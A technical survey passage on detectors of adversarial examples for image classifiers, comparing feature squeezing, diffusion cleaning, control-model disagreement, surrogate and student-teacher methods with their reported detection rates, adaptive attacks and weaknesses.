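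The detector runs the protected model on the original and on each squeezed copy. Its score is the largest difference between the predictions:

score(x) = max over squeezers s of ‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁

where g(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes, and the L1 distance ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The score is 0 if no prediction changes, and 2 if the model moves from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another.

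Suppose there are three classes, panda, gibbon and bear, and the model's prediction for an altered photograph of a panda is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). After smoothing, the prediction is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The differences are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.05, so the L1 distance is 1.40. If the copy with fewer colours gives a distance of 0.20, the detector uses the larger distance, 1.40, as the score. Taking the maximum makes sense because an operator does not know in advance which squeezer will work against an attack. But it also means that a clean image's score depends on whichever squeezer changes its prediction most.

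The operator needs only clean images to set the threshold. The researchers used half of their data to choose a value that at most 5% of the clean images in that half exceeded, then tested it on the other half. The detection rates below cover only attacks that had fooled the classifier.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
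| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds show that detection is much harder with colour photographs. Squeezing hardly affects the prediction for a clean digit, but about one clean CIFAR-10 image in twenty scores above the threshold of 1.14, which means that squeezing moves more than half of the probability to other classes. The detection rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that did best against the attacks in the test.

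On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of each type of Carlini-Wagner example, but only 20.8% of FGSM examples and 55.0% of those from the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM is a close relative of PGD that starts from the original image instead of a random point. The low rates are surprising because FGSM and BIM are older and simpler attacks. The researchers suspected that these two attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can remove, but in their own measurements BIM changed the CIFAR-10 images less than the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner did, in both L-infinity and L2 distance. The aim of the attack may matter more than the size of its changes, since Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that achieves its goal, while BIM keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps.

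An attacker could easily exploit a simpler defence that classified only the squeezed copy, for example by setting every pixel of a picture to either 0.49 or 0.51. The picture looks uniformly grey to a person, but reducing each pixel to one bit turns it into any black-and-white image the attacker wants. Comparing the two predictions exposes this trick, because the model is unlikely to give the same answer for the original and the squeezed copy.

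### Copies from a model of clean data

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) filters images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter description and then rebuilds the image from it. The autoencoder is trained only on clean images, so it should rebuild them well and attacked images less well. MagNet measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy, and how far the protected model's predictions for the two versions diverge. Feature squeezing also compares predictions, but it uses a fixed filter, such as a median, instead of a learned one.

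*Feature Squeezing* compares its detector with MagNet on the same attacks, using thresholds set to match MagNet's false positive rates of 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. MagNet caught 95.6% of successful attacks on MNIST, compared with 78.8% for feature squeezing, but only 50.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.9%. MagNet's learned filter was therefore better on simple images and worse on more varied ones, at least in this test, which the developers of feature squeezing ran. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had caught 84.5% of the attacks with a looser threshold that gave a false positive rate of 4.9%.

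Reconstruction error alone is a weak signal for small attacks. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) describe this problem for generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*. A GAN has a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image comes from the training data rather than from G. To reconstruct an input, the detector searches for the z that produces the most similar image. Wang and colleagues report that an attack often has little effect on the reconstruction error, and that D often fails to detect the attack too.

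The first of these failures has a geometric cause. The generator can produce only a fixed set of images, and the reconstruction error depends on the distance from the input to the nearest one. A small attack can change this distance only slightly, as with the stored photographs in the previous section.

Wang and colleagues get around this by making the repertoire depend on the protected model's answer. Their generator takes a class label as well as random numbers, and their discriminator also estimates the probability of each class. For an input x that the protected model assigns to class ĉ, the detector computes three values:

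- S_R = D(x), the probability that x is a real image
- S_C = p_D(ĉ|x), the discriminator's probability for the class that the protected model chose
- S_g = min over z of ‖x − G(z|ĉ)‖², the reconstruction error when the generator may draw only images of class ĉ

If an attacker alters a handwritten 6 so that the protected model classifies it as a 7, the generator must reconstruct the image as a 7. No 7 looks much like a 6, so the reconstruction error is large even if the attacker's change was small. The discriminator will also give class 7 a low probability unless the attack fools it too, so S_C in effect uses the discriminator as a control model.

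The detector can combine the discriminator's two outputs by adding their logarithms, S_d = log D(x) + log p_D(ĉ|x). For a clean image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, the sum is −0.16. For an attacked image with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.02, it is −4.27, and nearly all of the drop comes from the class probability.

The method can model the features of any layer instead of the pixels, but Wang and colleagues found that layers closer to the output were less useful for detection. This agrees with Zizzo and colleagues' observation that an attacked input comes to resemble its target class as it passes through the network. The main practical limit is the GAN, because training can fail and leave a generator that produces only a few kinds of image. This becomes more likely as the number of classes grows. A poor generator also reconstructs clean images badly, which raises the error for legitimate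 inputs.

### Cleaning with a diffusion model

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures step by step. DiffPure, a defence that Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses one to clean inputs. It adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. The result should look like the picture before the attack. As with the strength of a squeezer, too little noise leaves the attack intact, and too much destroys details that the classifier needs.

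DiffPure was designed to help a model classify attacked images correctly. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a detector by computing the L1 distance between the protected model's predictions before and after cleaning. This is the feature squeezing score with DiffPure as the only squeezer, and a much more elaborate one. They used this detector as a baseline for their own, which compares the protected model with a control model.

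Han and colleagues also tested EPS-AD, a 2023 detector that uses a diffusion model without producing a cleaned copy. Given a noisy image, a diffusion model estimates the direction of change that would make the image look more like the training data. EPS-AD averages these estimates over several noise levels and compares the average with those for clean images, using the maximum mean discrepancy from the previous section. Unlike feature squeezing or DiffPure, it needs attacked samples for training. Han and colleagues trained it on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 FGSM examples with a budget of 1/255.

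### Covering parts of the picture

People can usually recognise an object when something hides part of it. In November 2025, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, proposed a detector that tests whether the same is true of a model's prediction. It slides a small dark square across the image, runs the model at every position, and measures how uncertain the model is on average. The score is called Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy:

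H(I) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

where n is the number of positions of the square, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives class j when the square is at position i. The inner sum is the entropy of a single prediction, which is 0 if the model is certain and reaches its maximum if all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, the maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

The default threshold of 0.1 is strict. A three-class prediction of 99%, 0.5% and 0.5% has an entropy of 0.09, but one of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.16. A clean image therefore passes only if the model remains almost certain wherever the square is. This may explain why the detector depends heavily on an accurate classifier. With 7 × 7 squares, the detector's accuracy across ten attacks ranged from 62.5% to 96% when the classifier was 96% accurate, but from 52% to 78% when the classifier was 80.8% accurate.

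The score can also miss changes in the predicted class, which Li and colleagues say it measures along with changes in confidence. The formula computes the entropy at each position separately and then takes the average. If the model predicted "cat" with complete confidence at half the positions and "dog" with complete confidence at the other half, the score would be 0. In practice, a model that changes its prediction is probably uncertain at some positions in between, but the score detects only this uncertainty.

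These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 with the better classifier and 7 × 7 squares. JSMA changes only a few pixels, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. The test sets contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report.

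| Attack | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96.0% | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 90.0% | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 76.0% | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |

The detector flagged more than half of the clean images when tested against BIM. Even these figures are optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and recorded the best result. An operator has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack will come. Li and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the detector.

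They also compare the 76% for PGD with the roughly 47% of PGD examples that an adversarially trained model resisted, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of correct decisions on clean and attacked images together, where random guessing would score 50%. The second is the share of attacked images alone that the model still classified correctly among ten classes.

### Why strong attacks can look more stable than clean images

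All these methods except the GAN and EPS-AD rely on the assumption that a small disturbance will change the prediction for an attacked input. This is reasonable if the attack has pushed the image just across the boundary between two classes, but it fails if the image is far beyond that boundary.

A simple model with two classes shows why. The margin m is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one, and the probability of the correct class is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose squeezing lowers a clean image's margin by 2 because it blurs some real detail, and raises an attacked image's margin by 4 because it removes part of the attack.

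| Image | Margin before | Margin after | L1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Weak attack | −1 | 3 | 1.37 |
| Strong attack | −10 | −6 | 0.005 |

The detector catches the weak attack easily. Squeezing moves the strong attack just as far, but the model gives the wrong class almost all the probability both before and after, so the score is close to zero. The clean image scores much higher, so any threshold low enough to flag the strong attack also flags the clean image.

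The same reversal occurs in the experiments by Han and colleagues. The table shows AUCs for attacks designed without regard to the detector. The averages cover ten settings of seven attacks, and the last column gives the corresponding average for a protected model trained with adversarial training.

| Dataset and detector | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Average | Average, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
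| CIFAR-10, feature squeezing | 83.84% | 56.76% | 82.36% | 63.80% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 88.93% | 97.75% | 94.59% | 71.26% |
| ImageNet, feature squeezing | 91.50% | 24.48% | 76.14% | 67.34% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 96.38% | 97.59% | 92.83% | 67.43% |
| ImageNet, EPS-AD | 96.64% | 99.89% | 85.80% | 91.53% |

On ImageNet, feature squeezing was very good at detecting PGD with a budget of 1/255. At 8/255, its AUC was 24.48%, so in about three out of four pairs the clean image scored as more suspicious than the attacked one. Han and colleagues give the same explanation, that strong adversarial examples withstand squeezing better than clean images do. AutoAttack had a similar effect, with an AUC of 32.08% at 8/255. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with occlusion. The scores of PGD and BIM examples were distributed much like those of clean images, whereas JSMA examples stood out clearly.

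DiffPure did not have this problem and improved slightly at the larger budget, likely because it replaces much more of the image's fine detail than a median filter does and so can bring even a strongly attacked image back to the correct class. Han and colleagues ran an adaptive attack only against their own detector, so their results do not show how well DiffPure would work as a detector against an attacker who takes the cleaning step into account.

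EPS-AD detected PGD attacks at 8/255 almost perfectly, but on ImageNet it did hardly better than chance against DeepFool (55.48%) and the Triangle Attack (55.55%), a black-box method that uses only the model's predicted label. It reached 62.43% against Square Attack. Testing EPS-AD only with PGD would not have revealed these weaknesses.

### When the protected model is itself robust

Feature squeezing and DiffPure worked less well on adversarially trained models, which limits their use for catching the attacks that still fool such models. In the table's averages, feature squeezing lost 9 points on ImageNet and 19 on CIFAR-10, while DiffPure lost 25 and 23. Han and colleagues point out that adversarial training makes a model less overconfident, so its predictions change less when the input is altered. Both detectors rely on this change. EPS-AD does not compare predictions, and its average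 rose.

However, the averages don't show that feature squeezing improved where it had been weakest. Against PGD at 8/255 on ImageNet, its AUC rose from 24.48% to 72.00%, presumably because PGD can no longer make the model so certain of the wrong class. The largest drops were at 1/255, where the AUC for PGD fell to about 49% on both datasets. But these attacks rarely work against an adversarially trained model. PGD at 1/255 succeeded in 4.9% of attempts on the CIFAR-10 model and 10.5% on the ImageNet model. An average that weights every attack equally therefore understates how well the combination works for an operator who cares mainly about attacks that succeed.

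Squeezing may be more useful here as a filter than as a detector. *Feature Squeezing* tested it on MNIST against PGD examples with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. An adversarially trained model classified only 14.84% of the examples correctly, while an ordinary model given images reduced to one bit per pixel classified 87.60% correctly. Combining adversarial training with the one-bit reduction raised accuracy to 94.21%. MNIST suits this filter unusually well, so the gain may not carry over to photographs.

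### An attack designed for feature squeezing

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defeated feature squeezing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an attack that searches for images whose wrong prediction stays the same after squeezing.

*Feature Squeezing* replied with its own tests on MNIST. With a different classifier and a much lower threshold, the attack succeeded on 68% of images, and many of the results were visibly distorted. Limiting the change to 0.3 per pixel reduced the success rate to 1%. But this test clipped the changes from an attack that had no such limit. An attacker who knew the limit would search within it from the start, and would probably do better.

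They also tried making the squeezer unpredictable by choosing the cut-off between black and white at random around 0.5, which reduced the success rate of the unlimited attack from 68% to 17%. When the attacker prepared for three different cut-offs at once, the rate rose to 46.5%, although the changes to the images became even more obvious. They ran none of these tests on colour photographs, where clean images react much more strongly to squeezing and the detection threshold has to be far higher.

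## Comparing the protected model with a control model

A detector can also leave the input unchanged and check whether a control model agrees with the protected model. This works only if the attack does not transfer perfectly to the control model. If it does, both models give the same wrong answer and the detector finds no disagreement.

In the linear model from the first section, an attack moves the sum by εmn. How well the attack transfers to a control model depends on how many of the two models' weights have the same sign. Suppose the control model adds up the same input values with its own weights, and every weight in both models is either m or −m. The attacker's shift raises the control model's sum wherever the two weights have the same sign, and lowers it wherever they differ. If a share p of the weights have the same sign, the control model's sum moves by εmn(2p − 1). At p = 0.5 it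 does not move, but at p = 0.9 it moves 80% as far as the protected model's sum. Real networks are not linear, but attacks also transfer between them to the extent that the networks rely on the same details of the input.

### The Prediction Inconsistency Detector

Han and colleagues call their June 2025 detector the Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID). The protected model f names a label y, and the control model g assigns that label a confidence g_y(x) between 0 and 1. The score is

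score(x) = 1 − g_y(x)

The detector flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. These invented values for a photograph of a panda show four possible cases:

| Photograph | Protected model's label | Control model's confidence in that label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | panda | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Attacked, control model unaffected | gibbon | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Attacked, control model partly misled | gibbon | 0.45 | 0.55 |
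| Attacked, attack transfers fully | gibbon | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the detector flags the second and third photographs. "Gibbon" may even be the control model's top prediction for the third, but the detector still catches the attack because the control model's confidence in that label is low. The detector does not flag the fourth photograph, which it rates as slightly less suspicious than the clean one.

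Han and colleagues protected two convolutional networks, VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, and tested each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The control model was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, which they trained further on CIFAR-10 for the tests on that dataset. The table shows AUCs over the same ten attack settings as in the previous section.

| Dataset | Training of the protected model | Average | Lowest for any attack |
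|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 99.29% | 97.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 99.30% | 94.90% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 98.31% | 97.80% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 96.81% | 92.23% |

VNI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer well, has the lowest value in three of the four rows. Stronger attacks on the protected model hurt PID's detection much less than they hurt feature squeezing's. Against PGD on the ordinary ImageNet model, PID's AUC was 98.45% at a budget of 1/255 and 98.54% at 8/255. PID's score does not depend on the protected model's confidence, so an attacker gains nothing by raising that model's confidence in the wrong class.

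The figures for adversarially trained models presumably cover only attacks that worked. PGD at 1/255 rarely fooled the adversarially trained VGG19, yet the AUC for this attack was 99.87%. If failed attempts had been included, the two models would have agreed about most of the attacked images, and the AUC would have been far lower.

### Four ways to score the disagreement

Han and colleagues also tried three scores that use the protected model's confidence as well as its label. One subtracts the control model's confidence in the label from the protected model's, f_y − g_y. The other two use the L1 distance between the models' predictions, either over the protected model's three most likely classes or over all of them. These are the average AUCs on CIFAR-10:

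| Score | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − g_y | 99.29% | 99.30% |
| f_y − g_y | 98.58% | 96.74% |
| L1 distance, top three classes | 98.75% | 77.76% |
| L1 distance, all classes | 98.96% | 78.94% |

All four scores work well for an ordinary model, but the L1 distances do badly after adversarial training, again because it makes the model less confident. An invented example with three classes (panda, gibbon and bear) shows how this can reverse the order:

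| Image | Protected model | Control model | 1 − g_y | f_y − g_y | L1, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean panda | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.86 |
| Attacked panda | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both models classify the clean panda correctly, but the protected model has much lower confidence, and the L1 distance counts this difference as disagreement. On the attacked image both models have low confidence, so the distance is smaller even though they predict different animals. The two scores based on the chosen label still rank the images in the right order.

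Some detectors instead compare logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. Logits preserve differences that almost disappear in the probabilities. With two classes, for example, logit leads of 10 and 20 both give the leading class a probability of more than 99.99%. But a plain classifier and an adversarially trained one may have logits of very different sizes on clean images, so the operator would first have to establish how much their logits normally differ.

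### Why a similar network makes a poor control

Before building the detector, Han and colleagues collected PGD examples that the ordinary VGG19 had misclassified as airplanes and gave them to four candidate control models. An ordinarily trained ResNet34, which is also a convolutional network, gave that label high confidence. The other three gave it low confidence. These were ViT-L/16, CLIP (which learned to match pictures with written descriptions), and an adversarially trained ResNet34. When VGG19 was itself adversarially trained, even the ordinary ResNet34 gave the wrong label low confidence. A difference in training therefore helps regardless of which of the two models is trained unusually.

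Another detector in their tests, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) of Tian and colleagues (2021), uses a control model much more similar to the protected one. The control has the protected model's architecture plus a layer that applies a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail. A small classifier then learns from clean and attacked samples how the two models' predictions differ. Han and colleagues trained and tested SID on the same attacks against the same model, which favoured the detector, but its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 87.58% with ordinary training and 77.56% with adversarial training. SID and PID differ in other ways too, so the control's architecture may not explain the whole gap.

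The control model also has to be accurate. These are PID's average AUCs with different controls, where ConvNeXt-S is a more recent convolutional network:

| Dataset | Control model | Protected model, ordinary training | Protected model, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34, adversarially trained | 95.14% | 92.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 99.29% | 99.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 98.36% | 98.37% |
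| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-S, adversarially trained | 96.93% | 95.06% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 98.31% | 96.81% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 95.34% | 94.28% |

The adversarially trained ResNet34 was the worst control model on CIFAR-10, where it classifies only 83.44% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.35% for ViT-L/16. CLIP was the worst on ImageNet, although its training differs most from the protected model's. Han and colleagues attribute this result to CLIP's lower accuracy on clean images. But an operator can use CLIP without any training data for the task.

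ViT-L/16 is also more accurate than the ordinary VGG19 it protects, which reaches 92.21%. But replacing VGG19 with the transformer would remove the comparison used to detect adversarial inputs, and the transformer is itself vulnerable to attacks made directly against it.

A control model can differ from the protected model in what it learns to do, as well as in its architecture. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a triplet network, a type of model from face recognition that learns from groups of three images to place the two from the same class closer to each other than to the third. The detector checks whether this network and the protected classifier agree, and is not trained on adversarial examples. The paper stresses that a detector should also catch attacks that make large changes to an image, and suggests that any model with different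 biases from the classifier could replace the triplet network.

### Why the control model's mistakes set a floor

The simplest rule flags an input whenever the two models predict different labels. This rule has no threshold, so the operator cannot lower the false positive rate without changing one of the models. If the protected model classifies a clean image correctly, the detector produces a false positive exactly when the control model misclassifies it.

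When the protected model is wrong and the control model is right, the detector also flags a clean image, although this alarm may be useful. Suppose that the models have accuracies a and b on clean inputs. They must disagree on at least |a − b| of the inputs, because the more accurate model is right on at least that share while the other is wrong. They can disagree on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), which happens if they never make a mistake on the same image. The accuracies that Han and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 give these limits:

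| Protected model | Control model | Least possible disagreement | Greatest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ordinary (92.21%) | ViT-L/16 (98.35%) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| VGG19, adversarially trained (74.19%) | ViT-L/16 (98.35%) | 24.2% | 27.5% |
| VGG19, ordinary (92.21%) | ResNet34, adversarially trained (83.44%) | 8.8% | 24.4% |

A rule that compares the two models' labels would flag about a quarter of all clean images for the adversarially trained VGG19. PID's AUC for the same pair is 99.30%, but Han and colleagues selected images that the protected model classified correctly, so this figure appears to leave out the clean images that VGG19 gets wrong. An operator can't leave those images out, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

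PID compares confidences instead of labels, so the operator can reduce false alarms by raising a threshold. But the control model's mistakes still matter. If the control model gives the correct label of a clean image a confidence of only 0.01, the image scores 0.99, as high as many attacks. A threshold high enough to let that image through also lets through every attack with the same score or a lower one.

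### An attack on both models at once

The attacks so far targeted only the protected model. In their adaptive test, Han and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows both models in full and wants both to give the same wrong label t. The attack looks for a change r that minimises

L(f(x + r), t) + λ · L(g(x + r), t)

while no value changes by more than 8/255. They set λ to 1, which gives the two losses equal weight, and searched with PGD. This is how the AUC changed:

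| Dataset | Training of the protected model | PGD on the protected model alone | PGD on both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 98.54% | 58.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 99.68% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 98.54% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 96.17% | 86.00% |

For the ordinary VGG19, the detector did only slightly better than chance. Han and colleagues conclude from the higher figures that pairing the detector with a robust model can mitigate even extremely strong adaptive attacks. This is plausible because an attacker who must work harder to fool the protected model has less of the budget left for the control model.

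But one attack with one setting is weak evidence for that conclusion. The 58.13% result shows a weakness because the attack worked, but the 86% and 87% results are only upper bounds on the detector's performance, and a better search might lower them. With λ at 1, the model with the steeper loss may dominate the search, and other values could balance the two models better. The attack also targets a particular wrong label, while a real attacker often needs only some wrong label that both models predict. On CIFAR-10, such an attacker could try all nine wrong classes and keep the one that works best.

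The AUC also does not measure how often an attempted attack both fools the protected model and passes the detector at the chosen threshold, which is what an operator most needs to know. Han and colleagues do not report this rate. The system may be safer than one would expect from an AUC of 87% if the combined attack seldom fools the adversarially trained model, but if it often does, a sizeable share of the successful attacks probably gets past the detector.

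Han and colleagues describe an attacker with full knowledge as an idealised case, but their design makes this attacker fairly realistic. The ViT-L/16 used to protect the ImageNet models has publicly downloadable weights, and so does CLIP. An attacker who guesses which public model serves as the control can include it in the search for adversarial inputs without access to the detector. Han and colleagues tested transfer from substitute models, but these resembled the protected models, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who prepares for a vision transformer.

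### Simple surrogates for a deep network

A control model can learn from the protected model's answers instead of the true labels. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) trained simple classifiers this way, such as logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours and support vector machines. They expected a simple model to react differently to small changes designed for a deep network. A surrogate that also copies the protected model's mistakes disagrees with it less often on clean inputs. The minimum false alarm rate therefore depends on how closely the surrogate imitates the protected model, and only indirectly on the surrogate's accuracy.

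They tested three rules:

- Prediction Deviation flags an input if the surrogate and the protected model name different labels.
- Distance Deviation flags it if the L1 distance between their class probabilities exceeds a threshold.
- Confidence Drop flags it if the surrogate has low confidence in its own prediction, whether or not the two models agree.

The surrogates could use the raw pixels, a summary of the edges in the picture, or the features that the protected network passes to its last layer. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, surrogates that used pixels or edges were too inaccurate, which left only the network's own features. This is an awkward compromise, because the surrogates are then no longer independent of the network and start from features that the attack has already altered.

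The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for attacks that fooled the protected network. The last column combines the first and third rules. The numbers after FGSM and PGD are the budgets.

| | Labels | Distance | Confidence | Labels and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 83.6% | 68.5% | 53.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 83.0% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 83.3% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 81.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
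| PGD, 0.1 | 56.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, 0.3 | 22.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 4.1% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 4.7% |

Comparing labels worked better against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which make changes as small as possible, and comparing confidence worked better against PGD. A likely explanation is that PGD alters the network's features so much that the surrogate often follows it to the same wrong label, but with a different degree of confidence. The combination gets the benefit of both rules, and Feldsar and colleagues recommend it. (They give its overall detection rate as 98.26%, but the two summary measures in the same table only fit 93.26%, so the higher number is probably a misprint.)

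The smallest PGD budget in these tests was 0.1, or about 25/255, which is three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The perfect detection rates therefore don't show how well surrogates would detect PGD at that limit. Feldsar and colleagues also chose the best of 31 combinations of surrogates using samples from every attack in the test. They describe the result as an upper bound. When they chose the combination using only one attack, performance on CIFAR-10 varied much more.

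The rules also differ in how often they flag failed attacks, which an operator may want to know about because they can be early attempts by a persistent attacker. On MNIST, comparing labels flagged only 6.7% of the adversarial examples that had not fooled the network, compared with 42.7% for distance and 85.6% for confidence. If an attack doesn't change the protected model's label, a good surrogate should assign the same label, so comparing labels won't flag the input.

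Feldsar and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the surrogate's type and settings but had to train a copy on similar data. They report that the detectors did about as well against this attacker as against ordinary attacks. This is encouraging for an operator who can keep the surrogates secret, but it does not cover an attacker who has the surrogates themselves, which is the case Han and colleagues assumed.

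### A teacher and its students

Some control models don't produce labels. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. The teacher is a ResNet-18 with the same weights as the protected classifier. Ten much smaller student networks are trained only on clean images to reproduce the teacher's features. An attack should move the teacher's features to values that the students haven't learned to reproduce.

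The detector measures how far the students are from the teacher and how far they are from one another:

e = average over i of ‖Sᵢ(x) − T(x)‖²

v = average over i of ‖Sᵢ(x) − S̄(x)‖²

where T(x) is the teacher's output, Sᵢ(x) is the output of student i, and S̄(x) is the students' average. It then subtracts from each value its mean on clean images, divides the result by the standard deviation on clean images, and adds the two. Clean images therefore score around 0.

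Suppose there is one feature and two students. The teacher's value is 5 and the students' values are 3 and 4. The squared errors are 4 and 1, and their average, e, is 2.5. The students' values average 3.5, and their variance, v, is 0.25. If e has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images, it contributes 4 to the score. If v has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes 2. The total score of 6 is well above that of a typical clean image.

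Rojas gave the students a different architecture from the teacher's because students with the same architecture might learn to imitate the teacher on attacked images too, and the discrepancy would disappear. He chose each student's final weights by their performance on a validation set of attacked images (FGSM examples), though he points out that the method doesn't require this.

He compared the students with three detectors from earlier research: the Mahalanobis distance, LID, and the class-conditional GAN of Wang and colleagues. He measured detection only at false positive rates up to 20%, because higher rates would be impractical. The table gives the average detection rate over that range, where guessing would score 10%. The attack was PGD at 8/255 and was not designed to evade the detector.

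| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 100% | 92% | 44% | 12% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| LID | 68% | 34% | 35% | 27% |
| GAN | 6% | 68% | 78% | not tested |
| Classifier's accuracy under attack | 99.1% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The students did best on the simple images of MNIST and SVHN. On ImageNet, at a budget where every attack succeeded, they were hardly better than guessing. Rojas suspects that the students are too simple to imitate the teacher on such varied images. If a student often errs on clean images, a large error is only weak evidence of an attack, so the control's own mistakes limit this detector too, even though it doesn't compare labels.

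For the adaptive test, Rojas added the anomaly score to the attacker's objective and tried 12 settings for the balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. He limited changes to 0.1 per input value and counted an attack as successful if it both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector at a false positive rate of 10%. On SVHN, the best setting succeeded about 20% of the time against the students, but almost always against the other three detectors. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it succeeded at a high rate against all the detectors. The success rate varied considerably with the balance, which is another reason to be cautious about a test that tries only one setting.

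The attack failed against every detector on MNIST, but this may be due more to the classifier than to the detectors. At 16/255 (about 0.06), below the limit of 0.1, the MNIST classifier still got 95.8% of images right under ordinary PGD. Rojas also kept the search short, with 20 steps and no random restarts, because trying all the settings on one image already took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card. An attacker who needs only one image to get through could run a much longer search.

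### Small networks that read the inner layers

A detector may not need a whole second model if small networks can check the protected model's features layer by layer. NIC and observer networks are earlier detectors of this type. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) introduced U-CAN, which attaches a small block to each of several inner layers and leaves the protected model's weights unchanged. Each block trains only on clean images and turns its layer's output into a short list of features.

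The training uses ArcFace, a loss function from face recognition. It gives each class a central direction and measures the angle between that direction and an image's features. During training, ArcFace adds a margin to the angle for the correct class. With a margin of 20°, for example, an image at 30° from the centre of its class counts as if it were at 50°, which lowers its cosine similarity from 0.87 to 0.64. The block must therefore pull the image closer to the centre than correct classification requires. This leaves tight clusters with gaps between them, where an altered image should stand out.

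U-CAN needs another detector to turn these features into a decision. Mizrahi and colleagues combined it with Deep k-Nearest Neighbours and with Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which trains support vector machines on inner layers and rejects inputs whose representations at different layers are inconsistent. They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that are flagged). With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that flags everything scores 66.7%. The table shows averages over three datasets and three types of network at a budget of 8/255.

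| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours | 72.8% | 86.4% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| With U-CAN | 76.9% | 91.7% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| DNR | 68.9% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| With U-CAN | 79.7% | 95.1% | 88.3% | 85.8% |

This supports Zizzo and colleagues' point that ordinary features work poorly for neighbour comparisons and that training can improve them. But some individual results got worse, which the averages don't show. On a six-class subset of ImageNet with a ResNet-50, DNR alone scored 99.4% against AutoAttack, and adding U-CAN reduced this to 92.6%. DNR's low average comes largely from the vision transformers, where it scored about 66%, no better than flagging every input. U-CAN mainly improved the results on these models.

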